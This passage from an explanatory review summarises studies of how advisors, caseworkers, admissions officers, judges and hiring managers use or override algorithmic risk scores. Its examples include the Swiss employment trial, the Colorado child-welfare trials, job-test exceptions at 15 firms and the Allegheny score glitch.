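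Repeating the swaps many times shows how good a fit luck can produce. Suppose that of 999 swapped versions, only nine fit better than the real records. The real records then rank tenth out of 1,000, and they would rank at least that high by chance about 1% of the time.

Schechtman and colleagues also ran each test in reverse, to find actions that went with bad outcomes. An advisor who spots trouble early will often act for students who then do poorly, even if she helps them. Testing 20 kinds of action in two directions meant 40 tests for each outcome. The researchers corrected for this, and five kinds of action passed.

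| Advisor's action | Outcome that semester | Students who received it did |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | Grade average of at least 3.5 | Better |
| Asking the student to make an appointment | Grade average of at least 3.5 | Worse |
| Telling the student to correct their schedule | Grade average of at least 3.5 | Worse |
| Raising problems with progress towards the degree | Grade average of at least 3.5 | Worse |
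| Recommending a schedule | Enrolling again next semester | Better |

These five kinds of action made up 67% of the actions left after the researchers cleaned the data (5,615 of 8,385), which led to their estimate that two in three actions were "plausibly" expert. The estimate counts every action of a kind that passed, including any that advisors took as a matter of routine.

The word "plausibly" matters because Schechtman and colleagues define expertise strictly. The action must help the student, the advisor must have chosen it because of something the model could not know, and that knowledge must be the reason it helped so much. They prove that records of students' characteristics, advisors' actions and outcomes cannot establish all three conditions, because different causes can leave identical records. For example, a log might show that an advisor recommended a schedule and the student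 came back. The advisor may have learned that the student worked nights and found her a schedule she could keep, so she stayed. Or the student may have already decided to stay and therefore asked for help with her schedule.

The three actions in the table that were associated with worse grades are just as ambiguous. The advisors may have noticed struggling students the model would have missed, or their advice may have done harm.

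Another reason for caution is that the researchers paired students on the semester and on what the university knew when they enrolled, but not on their later college grades. Georgia State's alerts respond to those grades, for example when a student does badly in a course that later courses build on. An advisor who simply acted on such an alert would be treating two "identical" students differently because of information the software already had, so her action could pass the test without any private information.

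The advisors' written notes help to narrow the possibilities. Schechtman and colleagues read and classified 1,594 of them. Besides the personal and money troubles mentioned earlier, advisors responded to students' career goals and how engaged they seemed. In one example, based on a real case, a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the advisor helped plan a schedule with classrooms close together. A model using grades and aid records would not have had information about the condition. The notes are good evidence that advisors used private information, but weaker evidence of how often, because writing them was optional and advisors chose what to include.

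The study leaves open the central question of how unexplained scores affect advisors' actions, because the students' historical scores were not available. Without them, the researchers could not determine how often advisors overrode a score or whether a high score made a call more likely.

### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Wisconsin's public schools use an early-warning system that gives pupils risk scores. Schechtman and colleagues describe an evaluation of the system by Perdomo and colleagues, which used a *regression discontinuity*, a method that compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. Pupils who narrowly qualify for a warning should be almost the same as those who narrowly miss it, so if the warnings help, outcomes should jump at the cutoff.

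Perdomo and colleagues found only small effects on pupils. The reason is unclear because they had scores but no data on what schools did next. Staff may have ignored the warnings, or they may have acted on them and found that the help available made little difference. A college improving such a system would need to know which happened, because a better screen might solve the first problem but not the second.

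### What advisors think of the scores

Klempin and colleagues studied interviews from 2016 and early 2017 with 58 staff at nine public colleges. Twelve were administrators, 20 were on the teams introducing the software, and 26 were advisors and others expected to use it. Three of the colleges were still considering risk scores, three were setting them up, and three already used them.

Advisors and other users were more critical of the scores than administrators or the teams introducing them were. Staff at colleges already using the scores raised more concerns than staff at colleges still preparing for them. The concerns were about whether the predictions were valid, how to interpret them and whether it was ethical to use them.

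The study compared different colleges and did not follow the same advisors over time, so it does not establish that advisors lose faith in scores by working with them. The colleges that adopted early may have had worse software or more outspoken staff. The analysis also included only people who had expressed a clear opinion.

Advisors and administrators might reasonably see the same score differently. An administrator sees from the totals that red-flagged students leave far more often than average. An advisor who calls these students one at a time finds that most were going to stay, and such apparent errors can lead to algorithm aversion.

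### The Swiss trial

Employment caseworkers do work much like college advising. They meet jobseekers regularly, learn about their circumstances and choose among several kinds of help. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a randomized trial in Swiss employment offices. Unlike the college studies, the trial could record the prediction for each jobseeker, whether the caseworker looked at it, and what the caseworker then did.

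The Swiss tool went further than a risk score by predicting how many months of stable work each jobseeker would have in the next year if they started each type of programme now, or none. In one example, the figure was 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 after computer training, 4.1 after a language course and 2.7 after a course in job search. The tool showed the best options in green and the worst in red. The researchers built the model from the records of 460,442 jobseekers and updated its predictions every two weeks.

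In 2005, researchers randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to have access to the predictions and 137 to a control group. Caseworkers with access had an hour's introduction and remained free to choose any programme. The researchers also computed predictions for the control group's clients but showed them to nobody, to measure how often caseworkers would pick the recommended programme without seeing the recommendation.

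Caseworkers with access to the predictions chose the top-rated option for 12% of jobseekers and one of the options marked as best for 29%, the same rates as in the control group. Because their choices so rarely matched the top-rated option, the reason they ignored the tool cannot have been that it only confirmed what they already planned to do.

Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of jobseekers, and 15% of caseworkers never opened any. Hardly any caseworkers in Geneva opened them, and the researchers left that region out of most of their analysis. But if opening a prediction had led caseworkers to follow it in an extra 20 cases out of 100, the overall match rate would have risen by about 7 points, from 12% to 19%. The rate did not change, which suggests that caseworkers mostly disregarded even the predictions they opened.

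These were not the most hostile caseworkers either. Before the draw, the researchers had removed those who said they were unwilling to take part.

Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers were overconfident in their own judgment, or feared that the tool's advice would later become binding. Similar fears had helped to stop a Canadian system before any field trial. Another possibility is that the tool predicted months of stable work in the coming year, which many caseworkers did not consider the most important outcome. In a survey of Swiss caseworkers, about 40% said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation, 35% chose long-run reintegration into work and only 25% chose rapid reintegration.

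Too few caseworkers followed the tool for the trial to show whether the others were wrong to ignore it. Earlier Swiss research gives some reason to think they were, because it found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than a random draw would have.

In the United States, a national system introduced in 1994 left caseworkers much less room to ignore the score. It ranks people who claim unemployment benefits by their risk of using up their entitlement, then automatically refers them to services, highest risk first, until the places run out. Behncke and colleagues cite a randomized study in Kentucky in which assignment to this system shortened time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. That figure measures the effect of the referral, so it does not show that the score picked the people whom the services would help most.

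### Counsellors in Portugal and Flanders

Portugal's employment service uses a model to estimate each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, which means 12 months or more without a job. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes how the model combines the person's age, profession and time out of work with economic data to rate that risk as low, medium or high. The counsellor then decides what to offer, such as retraining, help with a résumé or job search training.

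In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) used mixed methods to study how counsellors worked with a score for the risk of long-term unemployment. They examined how far counsellors detached themselves from decisions once an algorithm was involved. They found that it was complicated for a public agency to achieve the fairness and equal treatment that governments hope scores will bring. Counsellors who respond to the score differently can reintroduce the differences in treatment it was meant to remove.

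Zejnilović and Lavado also worked on a field experiment at an employment service in an unnamed European Union country. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*. At six job centres, 156 counsellors saw a model's risk score and a label of low, medium or high risk, and could keep the model's assessment or replace it with their own. At three of the centres, counsellors also saw the facts that had most affected the assessment. Their decisions were worse when those facts included one that contradicted what they already believed (a later section covers the effects of explanations). Because the researchers randomized whole centres, with only three in each group, local differences could have affected the comparison.

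Unlike the Swiss caseworkers, these counsellors had to see the score. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), which appears to describe the same experiment, says they had to run the model and view its assessment whenever they registered a jobseeker. An employer can require counsellors to look at a score, but they still decide how much weight to give it.

Setting the score aside may sometimes be sensible. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared jobseekers in Flanders who were chosen for counselling by an algorithm, by counsellors and by the jobseekers themselves. The service used the algorithm for only a small fraction of people, and the counsellors appeared to have valuable information that the algorithm lacked. This fits the notes from Georgia State, and it means that low use of a score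 is not enough to show that professionals rely on it too little.

### What a risk score leaves out

An advisor can easily ignore a risk score because it leaves her with most of the work, which is finding out why the student might leave and choosing what to offer. A more detailed model leaves her with the same work if it only outputs a level of risk. According to Klempin and colleagues, the University of North Carolina at Greensboro had a model that combined 80 variables, from class attendance to distance from home, to sort students into ten risk levels.

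The score may not be a good guide to whom she should call first. Suppose a call would reduce one student's risk of leaving from 80% to 78%, and another's from 35% to 20%. A list sorted by risk puts the first student on top, although the second call would do far more good. Behncke and colleagues use *profiling* to mean ranking people by risk, and *targeting* to mean choosing help by its predicted effect. They cite research in which the risk of long-term unemployment was not closely related to how much programmes helped. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024) similarly objects that nobody has made a substantial case that predictions of long-term unemployment can stand in for estimates of how well the help works.

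People can use the same prediction for opposite purposes. The Flemish service has used risk scores to contact people at higher risk first, so that they get help sooner. Klempin and colleagues recall an allegation that a former president of Mount St. Mary's University, in the United States, tried to identify new students who were likely to drop out and encourage them to leave before they counted in the university's retention figures.

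Adding a recommended action does not by itself solve the problem, since the Swiss caseworkers had one and ignored it. Their screen showed the expected months of work under each option, but not the reasons for these estimates. A caseworker who was sure that a client needed better German might see an estimate that a language course would lead to 2.6 fewer months of work than no programme.

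## Whether showing a score changes decisions

The Swiss trial compared caseworkers who could see a prediction with caseworkers who could not. Researchers can also show everyone a score and vary the number to test whether the number affects decisions. Lee and colleagues did this at the selective American university described earlier, with 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions cycle.

### Two scores for the same applicant

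The researchers could not invent low scores for some applicants without knowingly putting them at a disadvantage, so they used the disagreement between their two models, which were about equally accurate. They computed both models' deciles for every applicant and randomly chose which one the admissions officers saw. The officers did not know which model a score came from. The models gave different deciles to 14,305 applicants (73.2%), and for these applicants chance determined whether officers saw the higher or lower score.

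Lee and colleagues define *algorithmic sensitivity* as the average effect of showing the higher score instead of the lower one:

algorithmic sensitivity = average of [*Y*(higher score) − *Y*(lower score)]

For each applicant, *Y* is 1 if the university would admit them after officers saw that score, and 0 otherwise. The average covers only applicants whose two scores differ. Nobody can observe both values of *Y* for the same person, but the score shown was chosen at random, so the difference between the two groups' admission rates is a fair estimate of the average. If the university admitted 12% of applicants shown with their higher score and 9% of those shown with their lower score, the estimated sensitivity would be 3 percentage points.

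Sensitivity can be measured without knowing which decisions were right. This suits admissions, where a university weighs many aims and has no definitive standard for which decisions are correct. For the same reason, low sensitivity is neither good nor bad in itself. An officer who ignores a score has a sensitivity of zero whether the score is excellent or useless.

The university admitted about 4.4% of the applicants shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower one. The estimated sensitivity was 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Lee and colleagues found "little evidence" that decisions depended on which score the officers saw.

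### How large an effect the experiment allows

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Because the university admitted only 5.44% of applicants overall, an effect of one point would be large in relative terms. At the top of the interval, an applicant's chance of admission would rise from 4.0% to about 5.0% if officers saw the higher score, an increase of roughly a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that officers simply followed the score, but it does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

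The experiment also compared scores that were fairly close together. When the models gave an applicant different scores, the gap averaged about two deciles, and in nearly half of those cases it was only one. An officer who sees a 6 instead of a 5 has little reason to change her mind. Most of these differences were in the middle of the range, among applicants the university rarely admitted whichever score the officer saw. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if an officer saw a 2 instead of a 9.

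For applicants whose scores were further apart, the conclusion is less secure than it looks. Lee and colleagues report that the effect did not grow consistently with the size of the disagreement. But wherever the first model gave the higher score, their breakdown by size lists each effect with the opposite sign to what the admission rates beside it imply. For example, when the first model's score was three deciles higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower one, but the paper lists this as a fall of 3.7 points.

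With the signs corrected, showing the higher score raised admission from roughly 3.1% to 4.2% among the 7,875 applicants whose scores differed by two to six deciles, an increase of about 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.4. Among applicants whose scores differed by one decile, the higher score made no clear difference. The pattern is still uneven, with a negative effect for the 462 applicants whose scores were five deciles apart. Nobody planned this comparison in advance either, so the result may be due to chance. But it is a good reason to repeat the experiment before concluding that officers ignored the scores.

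If showing the scores truly had no effect, the reason could simply be that the models had learned to imitate the university's own past decisions. The models used grades, courses, essays and activities. Officers read all of these, along with recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports that the models didn't have, so an experienced officer might learn almost nothing from the score. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but they would have been even if no officer had looked at the scores.

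Finally, every applicant in the experiment had a score. The university wanted the scores to help officers decide which applications to read early and to catch strong applicants they might overlook. If having scores on the screen changed the order in which officers read applications, or how carefully they read them, it would have done so for both groups, and comparing the groups would not show the effect. Measuring it would take a third group of applicants with no score.

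Lee and colleagues point out that their result could come from officers who give the score almost no weight, or from officers who rely on it but treat it as a rough guide, so that small differences in the score do not change their decisions. If a college replaced its model with a much worse one, the second group's decisions would suffer far more than the first's.

### How caseworkers talked about their scores

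*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. These are more direct evidence than admission rates, which cannot show what an officer thought when she read a score. In 41 meetings, teams discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided whether to send an investigator to each family.

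Only randomly chosen teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the child would enter care outside the home within two years. The model used 460 facts, mostly from child welfare and benefits records, and nothing from the new report about the child. Teams were supposed to form their own view before looking at the score. Every caseworker had three hours of training, but some admitted they did not know which records the model used or what the scores meant.

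Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores. When such a score matched their view, they accepted it and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone criticize a score that matched the team's view. Mid-range scores frustrated caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant, and another called mid-range scores "useless".

Part of the problem was the scale, which ran from 1 to 20. One team that could not decide whether to investigate saw an 8 and took it as a sign that the case was as uncertain as they felt. Fewer than 5% of children who scored below 9 later entered care, although an 8 out of 20 looks close to even odds. Even among children who scored 20, only 35% did. The screen showed these percentages, and a team could have agreed on a level of risk that called for a visit, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

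When a score contradicted the team's judgment, caseworkers usually found reasons to discount it. They often said that the model focused too much on the past. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the family's earlier problems were old and the agency had already investigated them. Caseworkers also suspected that the model gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, regardless of whether the drinking endangered the child. And they pointed to circumstances the model could not take into account, such as a child no longer sleeping at the home of the parent with the bad record.

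Some of these objections were sound, since the model did not use the new report. Others were guesses about an unexplained score. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Such guesses are hard to correct because someone who cannot see how the model produced a score can always find a plausible reason to dismiss it.

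Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse but took the uncertain evidence about the child's cuts more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, so she contacted the colleagues who were already investigating the family.

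The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate children with higher scores and found no relationship. That test is weak evidence, and less convincing than the transcripts, because its estimate is so imprecise. The odds of an investigation for a child scoring 20 could have been anywhere from about 0.15 to 3 times the odds for a child scoring 1.

Eiermann and colleagues do not think the caseworkers opposed the tool on principle, as a threat to their expertise or independence. The caseworkers followed the procedure, looked up the scores and even made a game of guessing them. They objected to particular scores rather than to scoring itself. But the tool was new and they knew that researchers were filming them, which may have discouraged open hostility. The researchers add that caseworkers have a weaker position in their institutions than judges, who have resisted such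 tools elsewhere.

### Better outcomes without following the score

Three of the same researchers ran the randomized trial in Douglas County. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk children and no less likely to close low-risk cases. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to show whether children were safer.

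A larger trial in another Colorado county did measure what happened to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children reported to child protection over 17 months. The trial randomized by household whether the team discussing the case could see a risk score, again from 1 to 20. Workers knew what the score predicted and what kinds of records went into it, but the screen did not show why a particular child's score was high or low. They were free to ignore the score, though their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

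Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17), with a 95% confidence interval from 43% fewer to 2% more. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them. The trial found no clear change in how often people reported the children again. These results are encouraging but not overwhelming evidence that the tool protected children.

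The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and seeing the scores did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. In both groups, the chance of an investigation was nearly the same at every score. A researcher who measured only how well decisions matched the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

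The score seems to have changed which children the teams chose to investigate within each level of risk. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. Investigators did not normally see the scores, so they are unlikely to have looked harder because of them.

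The meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams with access to the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and for children with a longer history they more often used words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's past left the team freer to ask what had changed. Suppose a child scores 17 because the agency has investigated the family three times. If the new report repeats an old complaint, a fourth visit may achieve little. If it says that a violent relative has just moved in, a visit may be needed. The score is the same in both cases, but it helps by leading the team to ask what has changed.

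The results fit this account, because nearly all of the benefit came in difficult cases, such as the half in which the team's notes expressed uncertainty. But the trial cannot show that the number itself mattered, because, as Grimon and Mills acknowledge, seeing any score may have reminded teams to think about the family's history. To find out, researchers would have to vary the score itself as well as whether teams see it, by combining this trial's design with that of the admissions experiment.

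*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who had the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but decisions about lower-risk children changed little. People later made fewer new reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

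The two trials concern different jobs, which may explain the contrast. The Colorado teams had a few minutes to decide whether a new report justified a visit, and the facts of that report mattered more than the family's record. The Northampton supervisors chose which cases needed closer scrutiny, a task that a risk ranking suits more directly. The trials also measured different outcomes. New reports depend on someone noticing a child and contacting the agency, so they are a less reliable sign of harm than hospital records.

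*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where, because of a software accident, teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study used this difference in place of random assignment. It reports that access to the score led teams to investigate slightly fewer low-risk children and to send some other cases to a gentler kind of assessment. It also reports that access had no effect for higher-risk children and that the effects it did have shrank over time.

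However, the morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different cases, and the researchers lacked exact records of each case's session before the tool arrived. One passage of the results also describes more investigations of low-risk children, not fewer. Vaithianathan led development of the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, but a developer has no obvious reason to exaggerate how quickly a tool's influence fades.

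### Judges

The Public Safety Assessment is a risk score that American judges use when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. Lee and colleagues summarize a randomized trial in which providing the score had little overall effect on release decisions or on what the arrested people did next. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered only one judge. It may describe that judge's habits accurately, but it cannot show how other judges would respond.

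An average effect near zero can also result from changes in opposite directions that cancel out. A score might make a judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others without changing the overall release rate. The judge's choices could still become better or worse, just as the Colorado teams chose different children while investigating the same share. Checking for this is harder in court than in child protection, because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

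Sentencing scores that Virginia introduced for people convicted of felonies influenced judges, according to a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that Lee and colleagues describe. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences, and those with lower scores received shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The improvement in public safety that the designers had expected did not appear.

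The judges may have trusted the scores and still been lenient towards the young. Young people reoffend more often, so a model that predicts reoffending will give many of them high scores. A judge may accept the prediction and still believe that a 19-year-old deserves less blame, or that prison would do more damage at that age. Counting every departure from the score as under-reliance would treat such disagreements about punishment as errors about risk.

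### How a score can change what people care about

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score improves a professional's estimate of risk without changing the rest of the decision, as supporters often assume. They recruited 2,140 members of the public online to act either as judges deciding whether to detain defendants before trial or as officials deciding whether to grant home improvement loans.

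Green and Chen divided each decision into two steps. A person first estimates the risk and then weighs it against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty or a poor family's need for a loan. Earlier experiments could not show which step a score affected. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The score might have changed how risky the judges thought each defendant was, or led them to give risk more weight.

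Seeing a score could change people's estimates of risk or how they weigh risk when making a decision. To separate these effects, Green and Chen modelled how likely people were to detain a defendant, or refuse a loan, at each level of risk they perceived. Suppose two participants both put a defendant's risk at 40%, but only one has seen a score. If people who have seen a score detain such defendants more often, the score must have changed how they weigh risk, because their estimates are the same.

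The scores made participants' predictions more accurate in both settings, but they also changed how participants weighed risk when making decisions. In the bail cases, participants who saw scores reacted more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk and granted 8.3% less aid. These shifts amounted to a change of policy that no legislature or agency had chosen.

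College advisors could be open to the same influence. A red flag gives Nadia's advisor information about her risk of leaving college but not about what she would gain from a demanding degree. After seeing it, the advisor might steer Nadia towards an easier subject, even if the advisor's own estimate of her risk has not changed. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and a study that measured only whether the flag improved the advisor's predictions would miss it.

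In an earlier experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the same researchers, Green and Chen, studied only the prediction step. They asked participants, also members of the public, to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether loan applicants would repay. Almost every way of presenting the score improved their predictions. But participants could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also responded to it in racially biased ways.

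These participants had no training, no colleagues to persuade and no real defendant in front of them, so they may have deferred to a score more easily than a judge would. Green and Chen reply that judges show many of the same biases as the public, and that members of the public in similar experiments behaved much as judges do when they use real scores. This comparison is more convincing for the direction of an effect than for its size. A figure such as 8.3% describes the simulated task and does not predict the size of the effect in a real loan office.

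### Telling the reasons for neglect apart

Professionals who ignore a score may already know what it shows, may find only extreme scores useful, may have goals the score doesn't reflect, or may have lost interest as the tool became familiar. Each reason calls for a different response. A college whose score repeats what advisors already know needs new data, while one whose advisors ignore mid-range scores might only need to print percentages.

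Admissions officers likely responded weakly to the score because it was redundant, since the models imitated the officers' own past decisions. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not record what officers thought before they saw the score. The Swiss trial did rule out redundancy. In the Colorado trial, the score seems to have helped even though nearly everything in it came from records the teams could look up themselves. A summary of available information may still be useful to a team with ten minutes per family.

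The Douglas County transcripts are the best evidence that professionals attend mainly to extreme scores, because the caseworkers said so as they worked. The Northampton result fits this pattern, but it could also be explained by foster care never being likely for a lower-risk child, whatever the supervisor thought of the score. The admissions experiment provides little evidence on this point because the two models disagreed least about the applicants at the top and bottom of the range, so officers seldom had an extreme score replaced by a moderate one.

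Competing aims are harder to detect, because a professional could make the same decision out of doubt about the prediction or concern for something else. Virginia's leniency towards young defendants suggests other aims, because many people think youth should reduce punishment. In Douglas County, most of the caseworkers' objections were about the score's accuracy, but some were about whether another investigation would help. Only Green and Chen's two-step analysis separates people's estimates of risk from the weight they give it, and their participants gave risk more weight after seeing a score instead of neglecting it.

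Only a study that lasts long enough can show whether people respond less to a score as its novelty fades. Judges in Virginia and the morning teams in the western county both responded less over time, which might reflect boredom or learning. A caseworker who has seen 200 scores can often guess the next one, as the Douglas County teams tried to do, and by then the score is redundant. In the Colorado trial, the benefit to children was similar across the first three quarters of the trial and absent in the last. The children who entered last also had the least time to appear in hospital records, so the drop may be unrelated to how teams used the tool.

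To tell whether professionals have learned from the scores or lost interest in them, researchers would need to record each person's judgment before the score appears and follow the same people for a year or more. Professionals who have learned from the scores will make first judgments that are closer to them, while those who have lost interest will start as far from the scores as before but stop changing their minds after seeing them. Douglas County came close to this by requiring teams to reach a view before opening the score, but the recordings date from the tool's early days and do not follow individual caseworkers from one meeting to the next.

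## When professionals override a score

An override helps if it rests on information the score leaves out, but does harm if it rests on a mistake or a prejudice. It is rarely possible to tell which from a single case. Suppose Tom's job test rates him yellow, for moderate potential, and the recruiter hires him over an applicant rated green. The company's records would look the same whether she had heard strong praise from his former manager or had just enjoyed talking to him about football.

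Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, show how to separate the two explanations over many decisions. In their model, a manager values each applicant at

(1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, which the manager can judge only roughly. *b* is anything else that makes the manager favour the applicant, including shared hobbies and honest errors, such as a manager's false belief that they can read people in interviews. The weight *k* ranges from 0 for an unbiased manager to 1 for a manager who considers only *b*.

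In this model, managers with better private information override the test more often, but so do managers with a higher *k*. A firm therefore cannot tell which kind of manager it has by counting overrides, but it can by looking at the quality of the people each manager hires. If managers overrode only when they knew something useful, those who did it more often would make better hires. If they make worse hires, some of the overrides must come from bias or error.

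### Job tests at 15 firms

Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that hired people for the same low-skilled service job, which was similar to data entry, test grading or call centre work. The firms had bought an online test with questions on computer skills, personality, reasoning and work situations. Based on the answers, a proprietary algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

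The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of the workers left within 99 days, although the firms paid for several weeks of initial training. Each firm introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare sites that already used it with sites that did not. Testing lengthened job tenure by about 25% and raised the share of workers who stayed a year by 7.5 percentage points. The colours therefore contained useful information, and at least some managers used it.

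An *exception* means hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. The researchers counted exceptions within each pool of applicants that one manager was considering at one site in one month. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. She has hired the yellow ahead of three greens, which counts as three exceptions. The most she could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow, so her exception rate is 3 divided by 19, or 16%. Dividing by the maximum allows a fairer comparison between managers with different numbers of green applicants or jobs to fill. The average exception rate was 22%.

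Comparing managers is fair only if they choose from similar applicants. A site with a long commute and a bad reputation may attract few strong applicants and lose workers quickly, whatever the manager does. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers at the same site and adjusted for the size of each applicant pool, its mix of colour ratings and the share of applicants hired.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, her hires stayed about 6% less time. The estimates imply that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th). Testing also helped much less where exceptions were frequent. It lengthened tenure by roughly 26% at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 9%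 at a site with a rate one standard deviation higher.

One weakness is that the records show hires but not job offers. A manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has turned down the job will look as if she overrode the test. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held.

### The applicants they passed over

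At these firms, managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired them in a later month, so the records show how some initially rejected applicants turned out. If a manager chose a yellow applicant first because she knew something good about him, he should have stayed in the job longer than the green applicant.

Applicants rated green who were passed over and hired later stayed about 4% longer than the yellows whom managers had hired ahead of them from the same pool. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the two groups stayed equally long, but it gives no sign that the yellows were better. The comparison with reds is clearer. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. These comparisons leave out applicants who were never hired, who may have been weaker.

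Managers' exceptions did not bring in meaningfully faster workers to offset the shorter tenure. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, covering 62,427 workers, about a quarter of all hires. Workers completed 8.4 tasks an hour on average. Those hired by managers with an exception rate one standard deviation above average completed 0.11 fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.08 tasks an hour.

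Even so, the study does not show that the firms should have banned exceptions. Nobody assigned discretion to managers at random, and some managers may have made good exceptions even though the average result was poor. Hoffman told the economics consultancy Analysis Group in *The Hiring Revolution* that the pattern varied among managers and that firms should guide human judgment instead of removing it.

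The job also gave managers little chance to add useful information. Workers did a single task alone, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on scientific grants which found that reviewers' judgments contained information missing from applicants' CVs and other measurable facts. An advisor who has met a student six times probably has more useful knowledge than a recruiter does after one short interview.

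### The Allegheny glitch

The best evidence that overrides can help comes from child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began showing its hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 when someone reported a child possibly in danger. The workers decide whether to *screen in* the report (send an investigator). The tool predicted whether the county would place a child outside the home and whether anyone would report the child again, then displayed the highest score for any child in the report. A placement score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, which only a supervisor could override.

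For more than a year, a technical fault made some database queries return zero instead of facts about the family. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with those the model would have given with the right data. The two matched in only 22% of 10,946 reports. The displayed score was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though usually not by much.

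The fault worked like an experiment that no researcher could ethically run. If two reports should both score 17 but the screen shows 17 for one and 11 for the other, workers who simply follow the screen will investigate the second family less often, while workers who have other good information should treat the two alike.

Workers were more likely to screen in a report for investigation when its displayed score was too low. Their odds of doing so were about 1.7 times the odds for a report whose correct score was the same and was displayed. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had one, but workers screened in these reports about as often as the ones with a visible flag.

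The errors were not random, which weakens the comparison. They depended partly on the facts of the case, so the family shown as 11 may have been at more risk than the family correctly shown as 17. Fogliato and colleagues therefore checked what happened after workers screened in a report. When the displayed score had been too low, the odds that the county later offered the family services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high. The workers had evidently noticed something real that the displayed score did not reflect.

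The screeners could notice wrong scores because they had other sources of information. They heard what the caller said, which the model never used, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. They still gave the tool some weight. After its introduction, they screened in 77% of the reports whose correct score called for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the other reports, down from 61%.

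Workers may have been worse at catching errors in the other direction, when the screen showed a flag by mistake. They screened in these 41 reports more often than similar reports, and the resulting investigations led to services less often. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but the pattern may reflect automation bias where the tool made disagreement hardest.

This skill may also disappear as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline workers, found that less-experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool arrived.

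### The racial gap in Allegheny

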